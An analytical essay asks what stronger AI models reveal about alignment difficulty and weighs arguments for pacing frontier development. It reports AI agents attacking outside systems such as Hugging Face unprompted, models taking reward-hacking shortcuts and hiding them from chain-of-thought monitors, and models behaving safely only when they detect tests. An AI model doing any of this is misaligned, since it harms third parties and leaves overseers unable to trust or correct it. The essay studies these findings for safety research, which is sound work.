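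OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out his position in a September 2026 essay, *An Alien Mind*. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！* ("Recursive self-improvement is really here!"), reports that he described the company's large training runs as experiments it cannot understand, with results that often astonish it. He also wrote that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how AI generalises (applies what it learned in training to new situations), and thought researchers were unlikely to develop one soon without help from stronger AI.

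So besides studying stronger models to see how they go wrong, as Belrose wanted, researchers can use them to do alignment research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already tried this. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, describes Claude agents that far outperformed two human researchers on one safety problem, although people had chosen the problem and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

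虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI frighten us", 2026), a hostile commentary on Pachocki's essay, objects that OpenAI would be using something it does not understand to solve the problem of not understanding it. The commentary concedes that scientists have often learned about the world with tools they did not yet understand. But unlike an early astronomer's telescope, a misaligned model could deliberately give its developers bad advice about alignment, and they would need an independent way to check that advice.

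Anthropic itself has doubts about the second premise. It says people may be unable to build and verify the tools needed to tell whether misalignment is fading or getting worse as AI systems build their successors. If so, even plenty of data from stronger models would not give researchers an answer they could trust.

The laboratories also give other reasons for continuing, and learning about alignment may not be the main one. According to 虎嗅网, Pachocki's strongest reason for quickly training smarter models was the need to defend against other people's AI. That reason could justify building a model that taught nobody anything about alignment, so it should not count as support for the information argument.

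Anthropic has also applied an argument about learning to the timing of regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew quite what form the dangers would take, so laws written then might have missed the important ones. Anthropic therefore asked only that companies disclose their safety procedures and test results, and planned to use that evidence to design binding rules later. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block a model's release. This modestly supports the third premise, since new evidence did change what the company recommended.

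### Did Anthropic ask other laboratories to pause?

News reports in June 2026 suggested that Anthropic had gone much further. Dawn's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control* (2026) began by saying that the company wanted laboratories to "consider" a coordinated and verifiable pause, a weaker claim than the one in its headline. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic advocated a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in different countries agreed to stop on the same terms.

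Both were reporting on *When AI builds itself*, which is about *recursive self-improvement*, the point at which AI systems design and build their own successors. The text is more cautious than their reports. Anthropic says it would be good for the world "to have the option" of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, so that alignment research and social institutions can keep up. It promises research into how laboratories could verify that their rivals had stopped. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if such methods existed and other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The terms that Fortune quoted come from a passage that describes what a meaningful pause would require but does not ask for one to begin.

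Anthropic says one company could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would mainly change which company leads. This weakens the third premise. If a laboratory finds strong evidence that alignment is very hard but will stop only when its rivals do, the discovery may change nothing until the rivals are convinced and they can all check on one another. The information is then worth much less than it would be to a single decision-maker, just as a trial's result is worth less when half of doctors ignore it.

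In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the same missing tools, both technical and governance, for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It also does not ask for a pause.

### Slowing down to study what exists

By September, Amodei wanted his own industry to slow down, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress since the summer. OpenAI reported that AI agents now did three days of work for every day its human researchers did (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). The second reason was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including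 those of the AI company Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that an equally misaligned but more capable group could cause a catastrophe.

His case for slowing down depends on how much people can learn at each level of capability. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, it could greatly reduce the risk.

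So Amodei accepts the information argument for the years up to 2026, but for later years he partly reverses it to argue for slower development. He wants to give companies time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders time to confirm that they have done so, without halting training. A medical researcher might reason the same way if patients were entering a trial much faster than anyone could read the results.

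If Amodei is right about 2023, Belrose's confidence in GPT-4 looks less well founded, because a model that could hardly deceive anyone would have seemed well behaved whether alignment was easy or hard. Karnofsky's position holds up better because he claimed only that people could learn a great deal from the models of 2023, not that those models would show every danger. Amodei's account also justifies his own company's decision to keep building. Someone could give the same account after every new model, since each one makes the previous ones look primitive. The second premise alone therefore can never establish when to stop, so the argument has to rely on the third and fourth.

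In November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He cited the benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and his belief that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that belief. The third premise needs this commitment, but it is hard to rely on without knowing what evidence would trigger it. Anthropic itself wrote in its June text that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki likewise says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but cannot manage the danger alone.

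Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group, thinks a year or two is far too short. He argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even if AI speeds up the safety research. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. Amodei and Lifland both value time to study existing models, and they differ mainly on how much of it alignment needs, which is unknown under the first premise.

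### Comparing frontier development with a trial

Some of these writers compare AI development with medicine or with experiments in general. The table includes their comparisons and others that none of them makes, added only to show how the parts of the two arguments correspond.

| In a clinical trial | In frontier development | Who makes the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | New AI model | Amodei, who also compares AI models to cars and airplanes |
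| Experiment | Large training run | Pachocki, speaking of experiments in general |
| Data monitoring committee | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors; the committee is an added comparison |
| Effect of the treatment | Alignment difficulty | Added for comparison |
| Standard treatment | Further work on existing models | Added for comparison |
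| Sponsor | AI company | Added for comparison |
| Participants | Everyone exposed to the model's risks | Added for comparison |
| Later patients | People who will live with later AI systems | Added for comparison |

Amodei's comparison with drugs is about the power to block a product that fails its safety tests. But regulators also control drug trials before the first volunteer takes a dose, whereas a power to block release applies only once a company has trained its model. Yet a model can do harm before it is released. According to 华尔街见闻, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on a model OpenAI had not released. Amodei's November proposals would partly close this gap by limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement and having evaluators present during development.

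The evaluators would have access much like an employee's. Amodei says they would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how well aligned its models and training methods are. He does not list advising whether to continue, which is a data monitoring committee's main task. An AI company could add that task, but the evaluators would need an agreed account of which results count against continuing.

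As in a drug trial, the sponsor has a financial interest in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. When he wrote, Anthropic was ahead in that competition and preparing to go public. Such a company earns money from the same model it is supposed to learn from, so it has a reason to overestimate what it will learn from the next model and to underestimate the risk. Someone else should therefore check Amodei's estimates, although this conflict of interest doesn't show that they are wrong.

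The comparison with a clinical trial is weakest for the participants. A patient can refuse to join a trial and still receive the standard treatment, but nobody can opt out of the risk that a company loses control of its model. Many of the people exposed to that risk now would also benefit later from what the company learns. This overlap makes the arrangement less one-sided than a trial, where the participants who lose and the patients who gain are mostly different people. But it also means that a large enough disaster would harm the people the information was meant to help.

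Alignment difficulty also differs somewhat from a drug's effect. A trial's sponsor cannot make a useless drug work by running the trial more carefully. Amodei objects to describing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models. Developers therefore need to learn, among other things, how much each extra month of work would improve safety, and they can learn some of this by working on the models they already have.

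## What can stronger AI models reveal about how hard alignment is?

People can learn how hard alignment is from a new model only if the model would probably have behaved differently had alignment been harder. How much their views change also depends on what they believed beforehand, and those beliefs vary widely.

### What people believe beforehand

People often state a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, but rarely a probability that alignment is hard, and the two can differ widely. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) separates them by breaking the case for worry into six premises. The third, which is close to a definition of hard alignment, is that building very capable systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do, but still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith gave this a 40% chance, assuming that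 the first two premises were true.

Carlsmith multiplied all six probabilities and got about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Someone who was certain of the third premise and accepted his other numbers would get about 13%. That figure is still low because Carlsmith also doubted, among other things, that people would build such systems by 2070 and that the systems would seek enough power to disempower everyone. A year later he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

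Surveys mostly measure how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from the audience of an event at Harvard, who were asked nearly the same question before it began. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, the wording differed slightly, and AI had improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, an earlier survey of people who work on AI safety and strategy, reports medians of 20% and 30% for its two questions.

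Published individual estimates of p(doom) range from 0% to almost 100% (Growiec and Prettner, 2026, *The Economics of p(doom)*). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns against comparing them directly, since many experts give no time frame and "doom" can mean extinction or only a permanent loss of control. The estimates also depend on each expert's assumptions about how hard alignment is, how fast AI will advance and how well governments and companies will respond. Two experts who both estimate 10% may therefore hold very different priors about alignment.

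Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. The survey doesn't establish whether reading more about the subject would make them worry more, or whether only people who are already worried read about it.

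The sceptical and enthusiastic priors that Spiegelhalter and colleagues used for drugs can be applied fairly naturally to alignment. A sceptic doubts that developers' current methods will keep working on much more capable systems, and might put the probability that alignment is hard at 80%. An enthusiast expects the methods to keep working and might say 20%. As in a trial, good results have to convince the sceptic, and bad results have to convince the enthusiast. But a sceptic in medicine can point to the many promising drugs that failed, while nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than people, so the choice of 80% or 20% is much more of a guess.

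### What a passed test is worth

The weight of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which here is the probability of seeing the evidence if alignment is hard, divided by the probability of seeing it if alignment is easy. Evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 should not change anyone's mind, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more the evidence should change it.

Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that a new model would pass a safety test with probability 0.95 if alignment is easy and 0.8 if it is hard. The model passes. The probability that alignment is hard is now

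(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.40 / 0.875 = 0.46

The pass was only weak evidence that alignment is easy, because its probability was 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.95 if it is easy, a likelihood ratio of 0.84. A failure would have been much stronger evidence that alignment is hard, because its probability was 0.2 if alignment is hard and 0.05 if it is easy, a ratio of 4.

| Prior probability that alignment is hard | After a pass | After a failure |
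|---|---|---|
| 80% (sceptic) | 77% | 94% |
| 50% | 46% | 80% |
| 20% (enthusiast) | 17% | 50% |

Many weak results can add up. Someone who begins at 50% would need 18 independent passes of this kind to get below 5%. But safety tests tend to be similar, and if a misaligned model passes all of them for the same reason, the 17 passes after the first add little evidence.

One such reason is that the model can tell it is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls this evaluation awareness and finds that its newer models often have it. Suppose that, if alignment is hard, a model passes every test it recognises and fails half of those it doesn't. If it recognises 60% of tests, it passes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 of the time, as in the example. If a later model recognises 90% of tests, it passes 95%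 of the time, as often as it would if alignment were easy, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass gives no evidence about whether alignment is hard.

Researchers can produce this behaviour deliberately. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four experiments with loopholes built into the training. In one, models received harmful and harmless prompts in different styles, and learned to behave safely when the prompt looked like a test and unsafely when it looked like ordinary use.

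Amodei thought the models of 2023 were too weak for their good behaviour to show much. Good behaviour is also weak evidence when a model is capable enough to recognise that it is being tested. Tests may therefore be most informative in a middle range of capability, and models may pass through that range quickly. Besides testing its models, OpenAI monitors them during training and internal use, and has other AI agents look for misbehaviour.

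### Reading a model's reasoning

Much of this monitoring depends on the *chain of thought*, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. If a model had to write down its plans to carry them out, a clean record would be much better evidence than clean answers. Suppose a model could keep its plans out of its written reasoning only 20% of the time if alignment is hard, and a well-aligned model would look clean 95% of the time. A clean record would then lower the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 17%, whereas the ordinary test would lower it only to 46%.

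In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), researchers used GPT-4o to check a stronger model, o3-mini, for *reward hacking* on programming tasks. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a good score without properly doing the task. Monitoring could be far more effective when GPT-4o read o3-mini's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. The researchers then tried penalising the model during training whenever the monitor caught it cheating. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but with too much, it kept cheating and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

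A few months later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that models' reasoning might not stay readable if companies changed how they train them. Further reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift from ordinary language. Even if developers never penalised the reasoning itself, training a model to give answers that look good could also alter the reasoning, because the same parts of the network produce both.

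Google has since published a case of direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts had also affected the reasoning. By the end of the run, terms associated with shortcuts were 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts were 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty was probably responsible, because in a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

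Anyone tracking only the wording of the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was becoming better behaved. But if the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, undisclosed ones roughly quadrupled. Dragan and Popa (2026) say in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the penalty reached the reasoning by accident, and they give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

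Developers can avoid that mistake, but a second problem is harder to avoid because it comes from making models better. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that could make OpenAI's monitoring less useful: solving problems without writing down any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. The first ability improved as models got better at predicting text during pretraining, the initial stage in which they learn from an enormous body of writing. Some changes in architecture also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could improve the second.

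The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, since a model that can hide its reasoning may not do so. They still conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor in this way. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with pretraining and wants every frontier laboratory to publish its own figures.

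OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) had reported more encouraging evidence in March 2026, finding that frontier models had little control over their written reasoning. By September, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on the chain of thought was "progressively diminishing". He mentioned both abilities that Wang and colleagues studied and added a third cause. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which indirectly puts pressure on the reasoning. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported the same general trend from the institute's own testing.

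The trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. The method needs no monitor, so the model does not learn to evade one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less readable, for example through training against a monitor, and all three became easier to monitor. It is less clear how much the method would help with a model that can do the dangerous part of its thinking without writing it down.

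### Is alignment turning out to be easy?

The best recent evidence that alignment is easy concerns how readily developers can shape a model's character. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash particular traits and values by training it on documents written for the purpose. Another post from the same team, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, traces most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour to pretraining followed by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples of good answers. Later stages such as reinforcement learning mattered much less, which surprised the team.

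An optimist could conclude from these results that a model learns what decent behaviour is from human writing, that a modest amount of further training brings that behaviour out, and that the heavy training that makes the model more capable mostly preserves it. Pachocki's report that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, was "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also consistent with this view. So is Dragan and Popa's report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, although it occasionally tried to game its grading during training.

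The main reply is that a good character may give way under pressure to achieve difficult goals. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on documents about aligned or misaligned AI, then gave it training similar to the company's normal process. Both kinds of document improved the model's behaviour in ordinary conversation by similar amounts, which would be odd if it were absorbing the values they portrayed. Neither kind made any difference when the model acted as an agent. In situations unlike those in training, additional reinforcement learning outweighed the effect of the documents.

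In Pachocki's plausible explanation, a model that starts out with well-meaning thoughts can learn to distort them to justify whatever achieves its objective, if developers train it hard enough on difficult objectives. He thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model. The attack on Hugging Face shows a related weakness, since OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that clearly went against the spirit of their training. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) also report in *AISN #79* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into companies' systems from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

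These incidents changed some minds. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay, quotes an observer who had hoped that giving a model a good character would be enough, but gave up that hope after the Hugging Face attack. It also quotes Seth Lazar, once a prominent sceptic about the danger of losing control of AI. He says the evidence since GPT-4 has repeatedly favoured the people he used to argue with, though he still doubts that AI will cause human extinction. Both are rough examples of bad results persuading someone who started with an enthusiastic prior.

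There are still reasons for optimism about alignment. OpenAI's experiment used a fairly small model, and the Google DeepMind team found that reinforcement learning mattered less in Gemini, though it warned against generalising to other companies' models. The incidents show that the training was inadequate, but not that adequate training would be hard to devise. If Astra really is much better aligned than Sol, OpenAI fixed part of the problem within one generation of models.

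But that last claim is only as reliable as the methods for checking it. The commentary on Pachocki's essay calls "significantly better aligned" vague and suggests a statement such as 50% less misaligned behaviour in typical tasks. OpenAI also finds Astra harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models, so a drop in observed misbehaviour is weaker evidence of better alignment in Astra than it would have been in Sol. Developers seem to have become good at making models behave well in conversation. The evidence is much less favourable for the systems people worry about, which are agents that work towards hard goals in unfamiliar settings.

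### Does the evidence carry over to more capable systems?

Even a perfect record of good behavior might be weak evidence that a system more capable than its overseers is aligned. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) calls the basic problem "generalization without room for mistakes", which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's point that alignment has to work the first time. Every observation comes from situations in which a serious betrayal would fail, and a patient misaligned model may behave identically to an aligned one in those situations. If it does, the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses stays close to 1 however many observations there are.

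Growiec and Prettner list the same problem among six reasons why alignment is hard. They also say there is a consensus that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Belrose counted as a success, will not work for AI that outperforms people at every job. That seems to overstate the agreement, but if they are right about the method, its good record with today's chatbots is nearly irrelevant.

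One reply is that people can test how well their predictions carry over to stronger models before they have to depend on them. They can use weaker models to predict how a stronger one will behave, then build or wait for the stronger one and check the prediction. This has worked at least once, when people studying the models of 2025 warned that readable reasoning was fragile and the warning largely held for the models of 2026. Wang and colleagues' link between better pretraining and unwritten reasoning could allow more precise forecasts.

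Carlsmith proposes a similar approach, in which developers would first make sure that a model behaves well in safe situations and isn't faking. They would then study how its behaviour carries over from one safe situation to another, until they could justifiably rely on the model in a dangerous one. Pachocki agrees that generalisation is the central difficulty but, without a theory, would for now rely on testing each model empirically.

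This reply is strongest if models change gradually, as Belrose expected. It is weaker for the first model that could get away with taking control, since no earlier model had that opportunity. Present evidence therefore bears mostly on problems that appear before a model becomes dangerous, and much less on any that might appear only afterwards.

Misbehaviour in a weak model is probably better evidence about stronger models than good behaviour is. If a model already finds ways around its training, a more capable successor will be able to find more of them, whereas a weak model's good behaviour may only mean that it could not do anything worse. Consistent with this, the models in IBM's experiments took more shortcuts as they became more capable. Some misbehaviour is an exception because it comes from misunderstanding what people want, which more capable models understand better.

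### Which findings needed a new frontier model?

Much of what researchers learned about alignment in 2025 and 2026 did not require the most capable model of the day.

| Finding | What researchers studied | Did it need a new frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising written reasoning can hide shortcuts | OpenAI's experiments of 2025, then a small run at Google | Not by 2026 |
| More reinforcement learning can outweigh documents about good behaviour | A model the size of o4-mini | No |
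| Extra training can make reasoning more readable | Models with damaged reasoning | No |
| Better pretraining improves unwritten reasoning | Models of different quality | Only to see how far the trend has gone |
| Astra behaves better than Sol but is harder to monitor | Astra itself | Yes |
| Agents attack outside systems that nobody told them to attack | Advanced agents in internal use and in tests | Probably |

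Even very simple experiments have been useful. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers trained language models on toy tasks and penalised them for mentioning in their final answers that they had cheated. The models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too, although nobody had penalised the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* had described this indirect pressure as a possibility.

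Small models can also help explain large ones. Astra is reportedly a *looped* model, which passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text, so it may be able to do more thinking without writing it down. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varied the number of loops in two looped models called Ouro on eight tasks. How well a monitor could follow the models did not change in step with their performance or the amount of reasoning they wrote. Such a study cannot show how monitorable Astra is, but it can help developers decide whether to use a looped design.

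The findings that did need advanced models were mostly about what those models can do, and obtaining some of them had bad consequences. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its security tests had taken sustained action against real people, far beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A weaker model might have had the same inclination but lacked the skill to act on it, in which case nobody would have noticed.

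A defender of frontier development could fairly point out that o4-mini was close to the frontier in 2025, and that today's cheap experiments are possible only because somebody once built such models. A result from a toy task may also fail to convince anyone until it appears in a system people use. So past frontier models were informative, and some results need confirming at full scale, but it doesn't follow that researchers have run out of things to learn from the models they already have.

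Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, has more control over its written reasoning than any current model. Nobody noticed this when Google released the model because the test for it did not exist yet.

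## Is it better to learn by developing or by waiting?

Researchers learned some things about alignment by building stronger models and other things by working longer on the models they had. Economists have compared these two ways of learning for new technologies. Their advice depends on whether people can undo a mistake and whether the evidence comes with time or from using the technology.

### Choices that cannot be undone

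In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice needs a stronger case than a reversible one when more information is expected. A government that leaves a wilderness alone this year can still develop it next year, but it cannot restore the wilderness once developed. If it compares only average forecasts, it will develop too readily. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open *option value*. It is a form of the value of information, so it disappears if nobody will learn anything before the next decision.

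Suppose a new technology has a 60% chance of being safe, in which case full use brings a gain of 10 a year, and a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it brings a loss of 12 a year. Once people have adopted it, they cannot give it up. The expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 a year, or 2.4 over two years, so adopting it at once looks worthwhile.

But suppose everyone will find out by the end of the first year whether the technology is safe. Someone who waits gives up the first year's gain, then adopts it only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is better even though adoption has a positive expected value in both years. If people could drop a harmful technology after a year, though, adopting it at once would be worth 1.2 + 6 = 7.2, and there would be no reason to wait.

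AI development involves both reversible and irreversible choices. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded, and a takeover by a misaligned system could be permanent.

Some writers want governments to keep their options open without slowing development. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation now while building the government's ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. The think tank IFP wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. Both proposals seem less burdensome than a pause. But the ability to regulate later is of little use if the first clear sign of danger is an irreversible disaster.

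### Does the evidence come from time or from use?

In the example, the answer arrived after a year whatever anyone did. But people often discover a technology's harms only by using it. In that case they learn nothing by waiting, and it may be better to start small. The table shows the expected gain over two years if people can expand their use after the first year but never reduce it.

| Use in the first year | If time reveals the answer | If only use reveals it |
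|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1.2 |
| One tenth | 5.64 | 5.64 |
| Full | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) belongs in the middle column. In their model, many industries can adopt a fast-improving technology that might cause a disaster, and some of them could not return to the old technology afterwards. Society grows more confident as time passes without a disaster, regardless of how much it uses the technology. The best path is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose.

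Joshua Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). He assumed that regulators discover harms from real-world use, so slowing adoption means they find those harms later. This generally favours faster adoption, especially if regulators can reverse it.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), João Guerreiro, Sérgio Rebelo and Pedro Teles also assumed that people learn from use, but their results support limited release more than speed. Nobody in their model knows in advance what harm an algorithm will do to others, but testing can reveal it. Requiring approval or tests is not enough to make developers choose what is best for society. When testing is cheap, requiring tests and making developers liable for harm comes close to achieving this.

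The case for starting small assumes that a tenth of the use does only about a tenth of the harm, which is not true of every AI system. If the harmful version does its full damage at any scale, the small start in the example is worth −3, less than any other choice. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice probably does harm in proportion to its use, but a model that could escape its developers' control does not, because a single copy might do the full damage.

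### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning by developing and learning by waiting together. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it can never scale back down. The firm and the regulator learn as the scale increases and as time passes, and these two sources of learning can depend on each other. For example, a side effect might appear only after many people have used a technology for several years.

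The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but cares less about harm or gains more from success than society does. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly how its interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome. That rule caps scale in each period at the level the regulator would choose if she ran the firm with only her own information. She raises the cap when the evidence is good enough and otherwise holds it. In setting it, she includes the option value of keeping the scale low in case bad news arrives later.

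A one-period example shows why this works. Suppose scaling up brings society a gain of 10 if the technology is good and a loss of 10 if it is bad, and the firm bears only a fifth of the loss. Society should go ahead if the probability that the technology is good is above 50%, but the firm will want to go ahead if it is above about 17%.

If the regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that the technology is good, she forbids the step and avoids an expected loss of 2. If she thinks the chance is 60%, she allows it. A firm that knows no more than she does will then go ahead, giving society an expected gain of 2. But if the firm's private tests will leave it either 90% or 10% sure that the technology is good, it will hold back in the second case, which raises society's expected gain to 5. A firm that takes harm less seriously than society does will stop below the cap only when society has even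 more reason to want it to stop. The regulator can therefore be sure of doing at least as well as she would by steering the firm herself. No rule can guarantee more, because the firm might have no extra information.

The guarantee covers the worst case, not the average. A regulator who is 40% sure would also stop a firm whose private evidence justified being 90% sure, and society would lose an expected gain of 8.

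Other rules can match the guarantee, but when the number of possible scales is limited, the moving cap is the only one that a regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. This matters because a firm that expects the rule to change may scale up or hold back now to get a better rule later.

The model makes strong assumptions. It has only one firm, so a cap cannot push development towards a rival, and the regulator can see how far the firm has scaled and stop it there. She also needs a prior and a value for each outcome to work out the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They don't think their result shows that AI needs a limit yet. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a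 great deal.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's main model is about finding out whether a technology is dangerous. They also show that a moving cap is still best when a bad technology can become good as researchers develop safeguards. How long to wait then depends on how quickly the safeguards improve.

### Four ways to slow the frontier

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) has more specific proposals for how the US government could slow AI development at US companies. The researchers call them tentative.

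| Proposal | Example | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause improvements temporarily | All computing power goes to serving customers | Companies could generate training data in advance for later use |
| Set minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak |
| Restrict the models used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
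| Cap the risk | Each company may create less than a 1% existential risk per month | The result depends on outside assessors' judgment |

Requiring companies to publish their safety research is a way to stop them from passing off capability research as safety work. Regulators would struggle to tell research that makes models safer from research that makes them more capable, and much of it does both. If a company has to publish whatever it does with that 25%, its rivals benefit from any advance in capability, so it has little reason to cheat.

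The researchers would prefer the risk cap if the government could run it competently. Under a cap, a company that makes its models safer can move faster, while fixed shares slow every company equally. But companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A 1% monthly risk is also far higher than other industries accept. The researchers note that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only about once in a billion flight hours.

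By one estimate, American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and China would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. Slowing down only in the United States could therefore gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain several years, and perhaps decades.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

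A ceiling on risk could delay development by more than a year if safety research goes badly. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline for development. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the deadline allows 12 more.

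In each month, the danger of an irreversible loss of control is

(danger of running the current model + danger of each step forward × speed) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger from every later model. Going slower doesn't avoid any of the steps, since the laboratory still takes all of them, and it means spending more months with each model. Delay therefore helps mainly if researchers use it to increase S.

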